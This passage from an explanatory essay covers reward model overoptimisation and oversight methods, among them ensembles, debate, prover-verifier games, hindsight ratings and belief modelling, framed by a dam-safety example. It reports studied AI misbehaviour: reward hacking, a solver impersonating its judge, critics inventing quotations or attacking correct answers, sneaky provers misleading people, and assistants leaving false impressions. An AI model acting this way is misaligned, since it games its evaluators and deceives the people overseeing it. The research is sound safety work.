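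They also prove a more encouraging result. If the error and the true score both have light tails and are independent, and the true score has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough makes the true score as high as anyone likes. Neither of the last two assumptions fits the dam example, because there is a limit to how well informed the official can be, and the errors may well be larger for misleading explanations than for sound ones.

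In an example from the same paper, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones. The highest scores therefore all go to mediocre answers, and selecting strongly for high scores does not improve quality.

When Kwa and colleagues examined two existing reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would score highly. If a language model had produced the best text they found in 1% of its responses, its KL divergence from the original model would have exceeded 13 nats, and its average score would have risen by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible text, but the extreme failure doesn't seem to explain the overoptimisation observed so far. A developer can rule out the extreme failure by capping the proxy, for example by using a predicted probability, which can't exceed 1, but a wrong explanation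 can still reach the cap if it is convincing.

Another option is to replace the KL divergence. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue that KL divergence is too weak and propose the *chi-squared divergence*. This averages the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, rather than the logarithm of that ratio, and subtracts 1. In the example above, it is about 100,000 for the system that scores above 1,000, and about 100 million for the one that scores above a million. It therefore heavily penalises making extremely rare answers common, which KL divergence penalises only slightly. Huang and colleagues prove that their method is robust to overoptimisation when a system learns from a fixed set of preferences. The change would do little to prevent the reassuring letter, because that letter isn't rare.

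Keeping a model close to the original answers at one stage of training may not keep later stages safe. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data can worsen reward hacking when a reasoning model is later trained on new answers. The failure occurs on answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

All these limits are hard to set in practice, because the best n or β depends on where the true score peaks. In the earlier example with reader error, a developer who set n using the official's satisfaction would allow over a hundred times too much searching.

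### Combining several reader models

If reader models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one should do badly with the others, as nonsense messages did in the picture game with 30 listeners. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores from a group of models, called an *ensemble*: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance between models.

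With invented scores from three reader models, each predicting the official's rating out of ten, the rules would work like this:

| Text | Three predictions | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty document with a glossary | 10, 9, 2 | 7.0 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Gauge memo | 6, 7, 6 | 6.3 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Reassuring letter | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

Unlike the plain average, the two cautious rules rank the memo above the empty document. The letter ranks first under every rule because all three models correctly predict that the official will like it.

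Coste and colleagues repeated the design of the 2022 overoptimisation experiment with five small reward models, and in some runs they used labels with random errors in 25% of cases. In best-of-n searches of up to 12,500 candidates, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but the plain average did when the labels contained errors. Ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

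In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. The rules worked well against model error, but this experiment, like the 2022 one, left out reader error.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences to train 25 reward models for each task and model size, starting from five separate pretraining runs (the initial training on general text). The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, but two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 candidates more than half the time. The experiment also found a limit to ensembles, which worked less well when their models shared a pretraining run than when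 they came from different runs.

Some exploits earned high scores from every reward model in the ensemble. Systems trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Summarising systems wrote too much when rewarded for quality and too little when rewarded for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but can't eliminate it when the members share errors.

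Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a simple formula to show why adding more models soon stops helping. If J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, five models give 0.6σ², and an unlimited number would still give 0.5σ². For errors no more extreme than a bell curve allows, Afrin and Shihab prove that the average amount by which the ensemble overrates the winner of K candidates is at most

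√(2 × variance × log K),

apart from any constant offset in the scores. With σ = 1 and K = 1,000, this limit is 3.7 for one model, 2.9 for five and 2.6 for infinitely many. In one test, four real judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones.

Disagreement between the models can't reveal an error they all share. If all five give the letter a 9, it may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 3 and all five may be overrating it. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation from the scores alone can distinguish them. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting shared error requires outside evidence or extra assumptions. If error is measured against the true score, readers' mistakes are an important source of shared error, because all the models learned from people who made them.

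They also tested five judges on 120 school maths problems, with 32 candidate answers per problem from a very weak model. Selecting answers by the five judges' average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges did on average. About 37% of the problems had a correct candidate. Using the lowest score or penalising disagreement was not clearly better than using the plain average. This differs from Coste and colleagues' result, although 32 candidates may be too few to show the advantage of caution.

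The most encouraging recent result uses a different measure of uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to reproduce part of the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network does badly on unusual answers, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward. The experimenters trained the network only on answers to the school maths problems in GSM8K, but also tested it on harder maths and general reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers at the best n and at n = 512.

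| Selection by | School maths | Harder maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus unfamiliarity | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Subtracting the penalty removed most of the decline on school maths and about half of it on general reasoning. On the two unfamiliar tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked even better, so using the reward model seems to have made the results worse overall there.

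A typical answer to a maths problem is often correct, but a typical letter about a dam may be reassuring whether or not the dam is safe. The method would probably reject the empty document but might well favour the reassuring letter.

Ensembles remain the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), which also describes models that predict a mean and a variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends predicting a whole distribution of possible rewards and deriving a single score from it. If the reward model is trained to predict approval, a better estimate of uncertainty still addresses only errors in that prediction.

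### Collecting fresh judgements

The developer can also retrain the reader model on people's judgements of the answers that the optimiser now produces, as in imitative generalisation. This is much more efficient than having people judge more random drafts. In the exploit illustration, 100 random drafts have an 18% chance of containing at least one exploit, while 100 winners of best-of-1,000 searches contain about 86 exploits.

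*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated retraining with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three, and some overoptimisation always remained. Restarting each round from the original system was the most reliable approach, though it left less freedom to optimise.

With real people, retraining can make the outcome worse. Suppose the official would rate the empty document 2, the memo 6 and the letter 9, but the reader model predicts 10, 6 and 5. The empty document wins. She rates it 2, the developer retrains the model, and the memo wins the next round, which is an improvement. If the developer also collects her rating of the letter and retrains again, the letter wins. From then on, each new rating she gives confirms the model's prediction.

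The second correction fixed an error in the model that had been hiding an error made by readers. The developer could avoid some of this by recording what readers believe instead of how much they like an answer. If the target were the accuracy of those beliefs and the correct answer were known, the letter's score would fall once the model learned that the letter makes people believe the dam is safe.

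### Checking with other models

An easily checked warning sign is a gap between the scores from the reader model used for optimisation and those from a *held-out* reader model, which plays no part in selecting answers. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data. Optimising against one raised the scores from both, but the scores diverged as the system moved further from its original answers.

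Both models came from the same pretraining data, so the gap may have understated the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run as the selector gave higher scores to the answers the selector scored highest than reward models from other runs did. A held-out model should therefore share as little of the selector's training as possible, and different people should supply the judgements it is trained on.

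Like an ensemble, this check can miss errors that the models share, and when the models disagree, it is hard to know which is right. Afrin and Shihab compared the rankings of two held-out judges from different model families. The rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where there was no answer key and the judges tended to disagree about which answers were better.

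They also propose estimating the ensemble's shared error with two outside checks whose errors are unrelated. On a real maths task with 80 pairs of answers, the resulting guarantee was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need around 100,000 pairs.

### Testing whether people end up better informed

Detecting reader error still requires a test with real readers and known answers. Band and colleagues came close to this with their trivia questions, but the test should let people read as they normally do.

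A minimal version could use a few hundred old dams, about half of them unsafe, whose outcomes the system can't look up or remember. People resembling the official would estimate the probability that a dam is unsafe, read one explanation, rate it, and then estimate the probability again. The explanation would be a random draft, the winner of a best-of-10 search or the winner of a best-of-1,000 search, and they wouldn't know which. Nobody would read about the same dam twice. The gain in accuracy would be the improvement in their Brier score.

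With an approval target, invented results might look like this:

| Explanation | Predicted rating | Real rating | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draft | 5.8 | 5.8 | +0.04 |
| Best-of-10 | 6.7 | 6.6 | +0.07 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 8.2 | 7.9 | +0.01 |

As the number of candidates increases from 10 to 1,000, the predicted rating rises but the gain in accuracy falls, which is overoptimisation. The reader model predicted the ratings almost correctly, so most of the problem is reader error. If the real rating of the best-of-1,000 explanations had dropped to 4, model error would be the more likely cause. If the gain in accuracy had kept rising, but by less than the predicted rating suggested, that would show only that high scores are inflated.

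The test doesn't have to be very large. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a difference of 0.05 between two conditions with 80% probability takes about 565 readings in each. At ten minutes per reading, three conditions would take around 280 hours, roughly twice as long as the human evaluation by Wen and colleagues. Repeated answers from the same person, or about the same dam, aren't fully independent, so the test would need somewhat more readings than this.

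The results would also help the developer choose a limit, in this example closer to 10 candidates than to 1,000. That limit might not work for new dams if the system knows much less about them than about old ones. Choosing among hundreds of settings by their test results would reintroduce the optimiser's curse, so the final choice needs to be tested on a fresh set of dams and readers.

Measuring only the official's final probability would still not detect that the photograph of the cracked spillway makes her more accurate about an unsafe dam for a bad reason. The test should therefore also include a question about what is wrong with the dam. Someone who had read the gauge memo could answer that water is carrying soil out of the core, while someone who had seen only the photograph would blame the crack.

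## Can a different training target make accurate answers win?

Searching less or distrusting unfamiliar answers doesn't change what the developer rewards, so the reassuring letter still scores high when the target is approval. A developer could instead reward a second system for exposing what the letter leaves out, or ask the official for her rating only after she has seen what happened to the dam. The developer could also keep her ratings but interpret them differently, or build a system that doesn't model her at all.

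### Rewarding a second system for objecting

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. If one system hands the official the reassuring letter, the other can win only by getting her to reject it, so it has a strong reason to bring up the gauge readings. Both systems are still trained to win the judge's approval, but one can gain only at the other's expense. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, because the liar has to keep a whole story consistent while the opponent needs only one flaw that the judge can recognise.

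*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two language models that had the story argued for different answers over three rounds, each using at most 150 words per round. They could quote from the story, and a tool marked the quotations that matched the text. The comparison was *consultancy*, in which one model argued for a single answer, wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

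To make the models more persuasive, the researchers drew up to 16 versions of each argument for their main results and kept the one that another model expected the judge to favour. This is best-of-n with an approval target. With the most persuasive models, judges chose the correct answer this often:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
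| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In tests with language-model judges, selecting for the judge's approval made the models more persuasive. This raised the judge's accuracy in debate, where an opponent argued back, and lowered it in consultancy, where one model argued alone. The consultant gained more from selection when it was defending the wrong answer.

The tool that checked quotations was probably essential. Khan and colleagues expect that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story. For the dam, the equivalent would be a tool confirming that a quoted gauge reading is in the records. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was most often because the debater with the correct answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. These judges were also better than average, because the researchers kept 21 of 30 people based on their agreement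 with one another and the quality of their explanations.

Results were weaker when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it reliably beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Some of the benefit in the story experiment may therefore have come from the debaters passing on information, which a truthful summary could also do.

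The same study also let the systems choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When there was an opponent, the judge accepted correct choices slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when an opponent helps. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic lowered the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise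 the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible. In the dam example, a critic would know far more about dams than the official does, but she could check only some of its objections. She could phone the dam's keeper to confirm a gauge reading, but not to confirm what the reading means.

### Debate with people as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment with human judges. The experiment comes close to the test with old dams because it checks people's beliefs against known answers, both before and after they read a debate. It covered ten little-known developments in science and technology, and about half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two specific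 statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

The debate group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that heard from a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance. Some of the debate group's improvement was easy to achieve, since random guessing would have raised its accuracy to 50%. The two groups' final scores are only nine points apart, and with 80 to 90 people per group, as the percentages imply, that difference could easily be due to chance. So the experiment is better evidence that debate can correct false beliefs than that it works better than a single consultant.

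Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. When language models were the judges, the results varied widely. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72% to 48%. So a developer can't assume that a model judge responds to debate as a person would.

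Debate also does not remove all reader error. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective puzzles with known culprits. When one side used manipulative rhetoric, verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The true effect could be smaller, because the study used only debates in which the rhetoric had already swayed at least one language model. The opposing side's text also stayed the same, so that side never pointed out the manipulation. A trained opponent might do so, but it would also have a reason to use the same rhetoric.

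A debater can also defend a falsehood without lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) notes that lying requires believing the claim is false, and finds that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. If both systems wrongly believe the dam is safe, the one defending its safety may well argue better, and debate can only expose errors that at least one side can find.

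### What happens when systems train by debating

In all of these experiments, the debaters had no training from the judge's verdicts. That training matters because it gives a system many chances to learn what the judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker, unchanging model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgements provide the reward.)

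In the ordinary version, the solver's reward was *r*, the share of eight votes in which a judge called its answer correct. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic, which read the solution, argued against it and earned 1 − *r*. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy eventually fell. The solver learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed and to write comments as if it were the judge or the critic. This impersonation appeared in roughly 90% of its solutions about 30% of the way through training. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

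With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak. The peak rose only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, while training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Staying near the peak is the more useful result, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

This protection depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. With a weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge accepted them. Letting the solver reply helped in that case. Critics learned to attack correct solutions even when the researchers had told them to confirm those solutions, because attacking earned more reward.

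The researchers think that debate training, by default, teaches players to exploit the judge unless they are constrained. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both experiments used mathematics, and neither involved people.

These results still suggest that debate has an advantage over combining several reader models, because an opponent can give the reader the information that corrects her mistake. But this works only if she can tell good objections from bad ones.

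### Arguments that nobody can untangle

The official can't review an analysis of ten years of pressure readings, even with a critic's help. In *recursive debate*, the two systems break a large claim into smaller ones until they reach a question she can settle, as in Shah's example of the 1,000 numbers.

The method fails if one debater divides an easy question into difficult pieces. Suppose a system argues that a dam is safe because 100 technical claims are all true. One of the claims is false, but neither side can tell which. The opponent may have other evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but it has to choose one claim to challenge, and that claim is 99% likely to be true, so the opponent will nearly always lose. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters.

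Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose giving the two systems different jobs.

1. A *prover* divides its main claim into smaller claims.
2. An *estimator* gives each one a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim in the same way, until a person can judge what remains.

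The opponent no longer has to find the false claim. In the example, the estimator can give each claim a probability of 99%, and the prover can't reliably identify one whose probability should be different. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument doesn't establish that the dam is safe.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computation than its opponent. (The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error, which the current version corrects.)

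The method also rejects some correct arguments. If all 100 claims are true but the estimator can't distinguish them from those in the misleading argument, it will give them the same probabilities and the argument will fail. An honest prover is only sure to win if it can find a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. For example, an argument that needs only 60 of the 100 claims to be true would still succeed if each claim had a 99% probability.

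Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is safer to reject an unstable argument, because people's judgements of the individual claims are imprecise. But in the official's case, rejecting an argument can be dangerous, because she may leave the reservoir full if the only available argument that the dam is unsafe is unstable.

The proofs also assume that the person judges the final question correctly. Smaller questions should leave her less room for error, but a confident tone or a misleading photograph could still affect her answer.

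### Rewarding solutions that a weaker system can check

In debate, the judge hears someone else's objections to an answer, but training can also make the answer easier to check directly. Elasky and colleagues describe *prover–verifier games*, which Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues studied in 2024, as a way to make a model's reasoning more legible.

The 2024 experiment used school maths problems with known answers. A small model, the *verifier*, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model then learned two roles: the *helpful prover*, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the *sneaky prover*, rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers retrained the verifier on the new solutions, including the ones that had fooled it, and repeated the process.

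Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. Kirchner and colleagues also gave solutions to people with little time to check them. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately but the sneaky prover's less accurately. Because training also made the sneaky prover better at misleading people, a developer would have to keep it away from users and make sure the helpful prover doesn't start behaving the same way on problems without known answers.

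The verifier is trained to predict whether a solution is right, whereas an ordinary reader model is trained to predict whether people like it. When the sneaky prover finds an error that fools both the verifier and people, the answer key still marks the solution wrong, so the next verifier can learn to reject it. Retraining on people's approval would leave the error in place. For solutions with known answers, the game therefore addresses people's mistakes as well as the model's.

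Applying it to dams would require many old cases with known outcomes. Even then, the small verifier might be able to check things that the official can't. For example, it could learn what rising pressure under a steady water level means and accept a memo that baffles her. People in the maths experiment already knew the arithmetic, so shorter and clearer steps were enough to help them.

### Asking for a rating after the consequences

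The official might rate the reassuring letter lower after seeing the dam leak. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, which shows people the likely consequences of following an answer before they rate it. Waiting for real consequences would make training very slow, so a model simulates them.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on systems that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. A shop assistant trained on immediate ratings can get a better rating by letting a customer believe that a television has a feature it lacks. If the customer gives the rating after seeing how the purchase turns out, the false impression no longer leads to a good rating. The researchers found that training on these later ratings served users' real interests better than training on immediate ones, including in tests with people.

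An immediate rating depends on what the official expects to happen, and the letter can change those expectations. If she rates the letter after a simulation, her rating depends on the consequences she sees. Liang and colleagues argue that this helps even if the AI system uses its own model of the world to produce the simulation. In the dam case, a simulation based on the system's correct analysis will show the leak getting worse, and the letter will lose its advantage.

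If the system's analysis is wrong, the simulation will repeat the mistake and the official will have no way to notice it. The developer has replaced a prediction of what the official believes with a prediction of what will happen to the dam, and an optimiser can exploit errors in that prediction too. This is especially likely if the simulator takes the letter as input, because the search may find wording that makes it predict a good outcome. Hindsight therefore corrects the reader's mistaken expectations only where the simulation is accurate.

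Rare disasters cause a further problem. Suppose that an unsafe dam left full has a 10% chance of failing within the simulated year. The official gives the letter 9 out of 10 if nothing happens and 0 if the dam fails, so its average rating is

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1.

If she gives the gauge memo 6 either way, the letter still has the higher average. Scoring a failed dam as −1,000 would bring the letter's average down to about −92. The simulation also has to run long enough for the harm to appear, which the conversations about skipped medication in the experiment by Williams and colleagues did not.

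### Working out what the rater believed

A developer can also use a model of people's beliefs without rewarding the system for changing those beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) begins with the robotic hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. Ordinary training treats a viewer's approval as a reward for holding the hand in front of the ball. If the developer knows the viewer believed the hand had grasped the ball, her approval is evidence that she values grasping, and the system can learn to grasp the ball instead.

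Lang and Forré describe behaviour as a list of features, each present to some degree. The evaluator attaches a value to each feature, and two sums follow:

rating = sum of (amount she believes is present × its value)

true value = sum of (amount actually present × its value).

Suppose that when the official rates the gauge memo and the letter, she cares about whether each contains the relevant evidence and whether it is easy to read.

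| Text | Relevant evidence, as she believes | Relevant evidence, in fact | Easy to read | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge memo | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Reassuring letter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The memo's rating shows that she values evidence at 6. She believes the letter contains evidence too, so the other 3 points of its rating must be for easy reading. Her rating of the letter is therefore useful for working out what she wants, even though it is mistaken. The letter contains no relevant evidence, so its true value to her is only 3, and the memo wins by 6 to 3.

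This only works if her ratings cover enough different beliefs. If she had rated only the letter, the 9 points might all have been for evidence, making the letter's true value 0, or all for easy reading, making it 9. With both ratings, the developer can subtract the memo's rating from the letter's to get the value of easy reading. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the true values can be recovered if every possible combination of actual features can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the combinations the evaluator believed she saw.

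They give an example in which this condition fails. An evaluator rates computer code but never notices a security flaw in any of it. Her ratings contain no information about how much she dislikes security flaws, so a reward that favours them fits her ratings as well as one that penalises them. Adding one piece of code in which she does notice a flaw solves the problem, even if she still misses the flaw elsewhere. Similarly, the developer might show the official a letter that openly says it ignores the gauge readings.

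In an earlier paper from 2024, Lang and colleagues represented a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events. They showed that modelling such beliefs can sometimes recover what people want, but in other cases their feedback leaves it ambiguous. Lang and Forré think features are more realistic, because people don't hold probabilities for entire sequences of events.

Everything so far assumes that the developer knows what the evaluator believes. If the belief model wrongly represents the official as having noticed the missing evidence, the inferred value she places on easy reading will be 9, and the letter will win again. The model could also make the opposite mistake and represent her as misled by an accurate summary that she understood and rated highly. The system would then disregard something she really wants, and it could dismiss her complaints in the same way.

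A small error about beliefs can have large effects in a long task. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study a different belief, namely what the people giving feedback think the system is capable of. Someone who expects a car to drive perfectly may prefer a short route along a cliff, which is a disaster if the trained car turns out to be clumsy. Under simplifying assumptions, if a person misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most

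δ ÷ (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. With δ = 0.1, the limit is 1 when γ = 0.9 and 10 when γ = 0.99. The result concerns mistakes by the person rather than by a model of her beliefs, but it shows how the possible damage grows when later steps matter more.

Lang and Forré prove that a broader belief model can replace the correct one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the correct one allows, and if the ratings still leave no ambiguity about the values. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this.

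The approach addresses reader error because it no longer treats a mistaken rating as correct. But the developer also needs to know which features are present. The official didn't know that the letter contains no relevant evidence, but the calculation above used that fact. On an open question, a person or a system has to detect that omission, which brings back the problem of getting an honest report from the system that watches the vault.

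### Leaving people out of the model

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* that developers should consider building advanced AI systems that model people as little as possible. They imagine a system that designs public transport for a new city, producing sensible-looking designs with convincing arguments and figures. If the system has no model of people, their approval is fairly good evidence that a design works, because the system wasn't fitting it to their tastes. If the system does model people, they may approve of a design only because it was fitted to win their approval.

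Likewise, an engineer's opinion of a drainage plan for the dam is more informative if nobody chose the plan for its predicted effect on engineers. A system trained only on pressure readings, soil and water would have little basis for learning that officials trust short, friendly letters. The vault's reporter could hardly learn to be a human simulator with no information about people.

This removes model error, because there is no reader model to exploit. Reader error remains, although the system can no longer target it. People may still misjudge a drainage plan, and if they search through thousands of plans for the most convincing one, they will favour plans that look convincing because of their mistakes.

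Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models is difficult and limits what a system can do. Current language models learn from text that people wrote, so they pick up a lot about human beliefs without anyone building a reader model. Even engineering data reflects what people want and how they work. It is also hard to specify a useful task without referring to people. For example, a "safe" dam is one that protects them.

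The official would mainly lose the explanation. A system with no model of its readers could calculate the water pressure or design a drain, but it couldn't identify which terms she needs defined or which misunderstanding to correct. She would receive pages of figures, and the engineers available to her would need months to interpret them.
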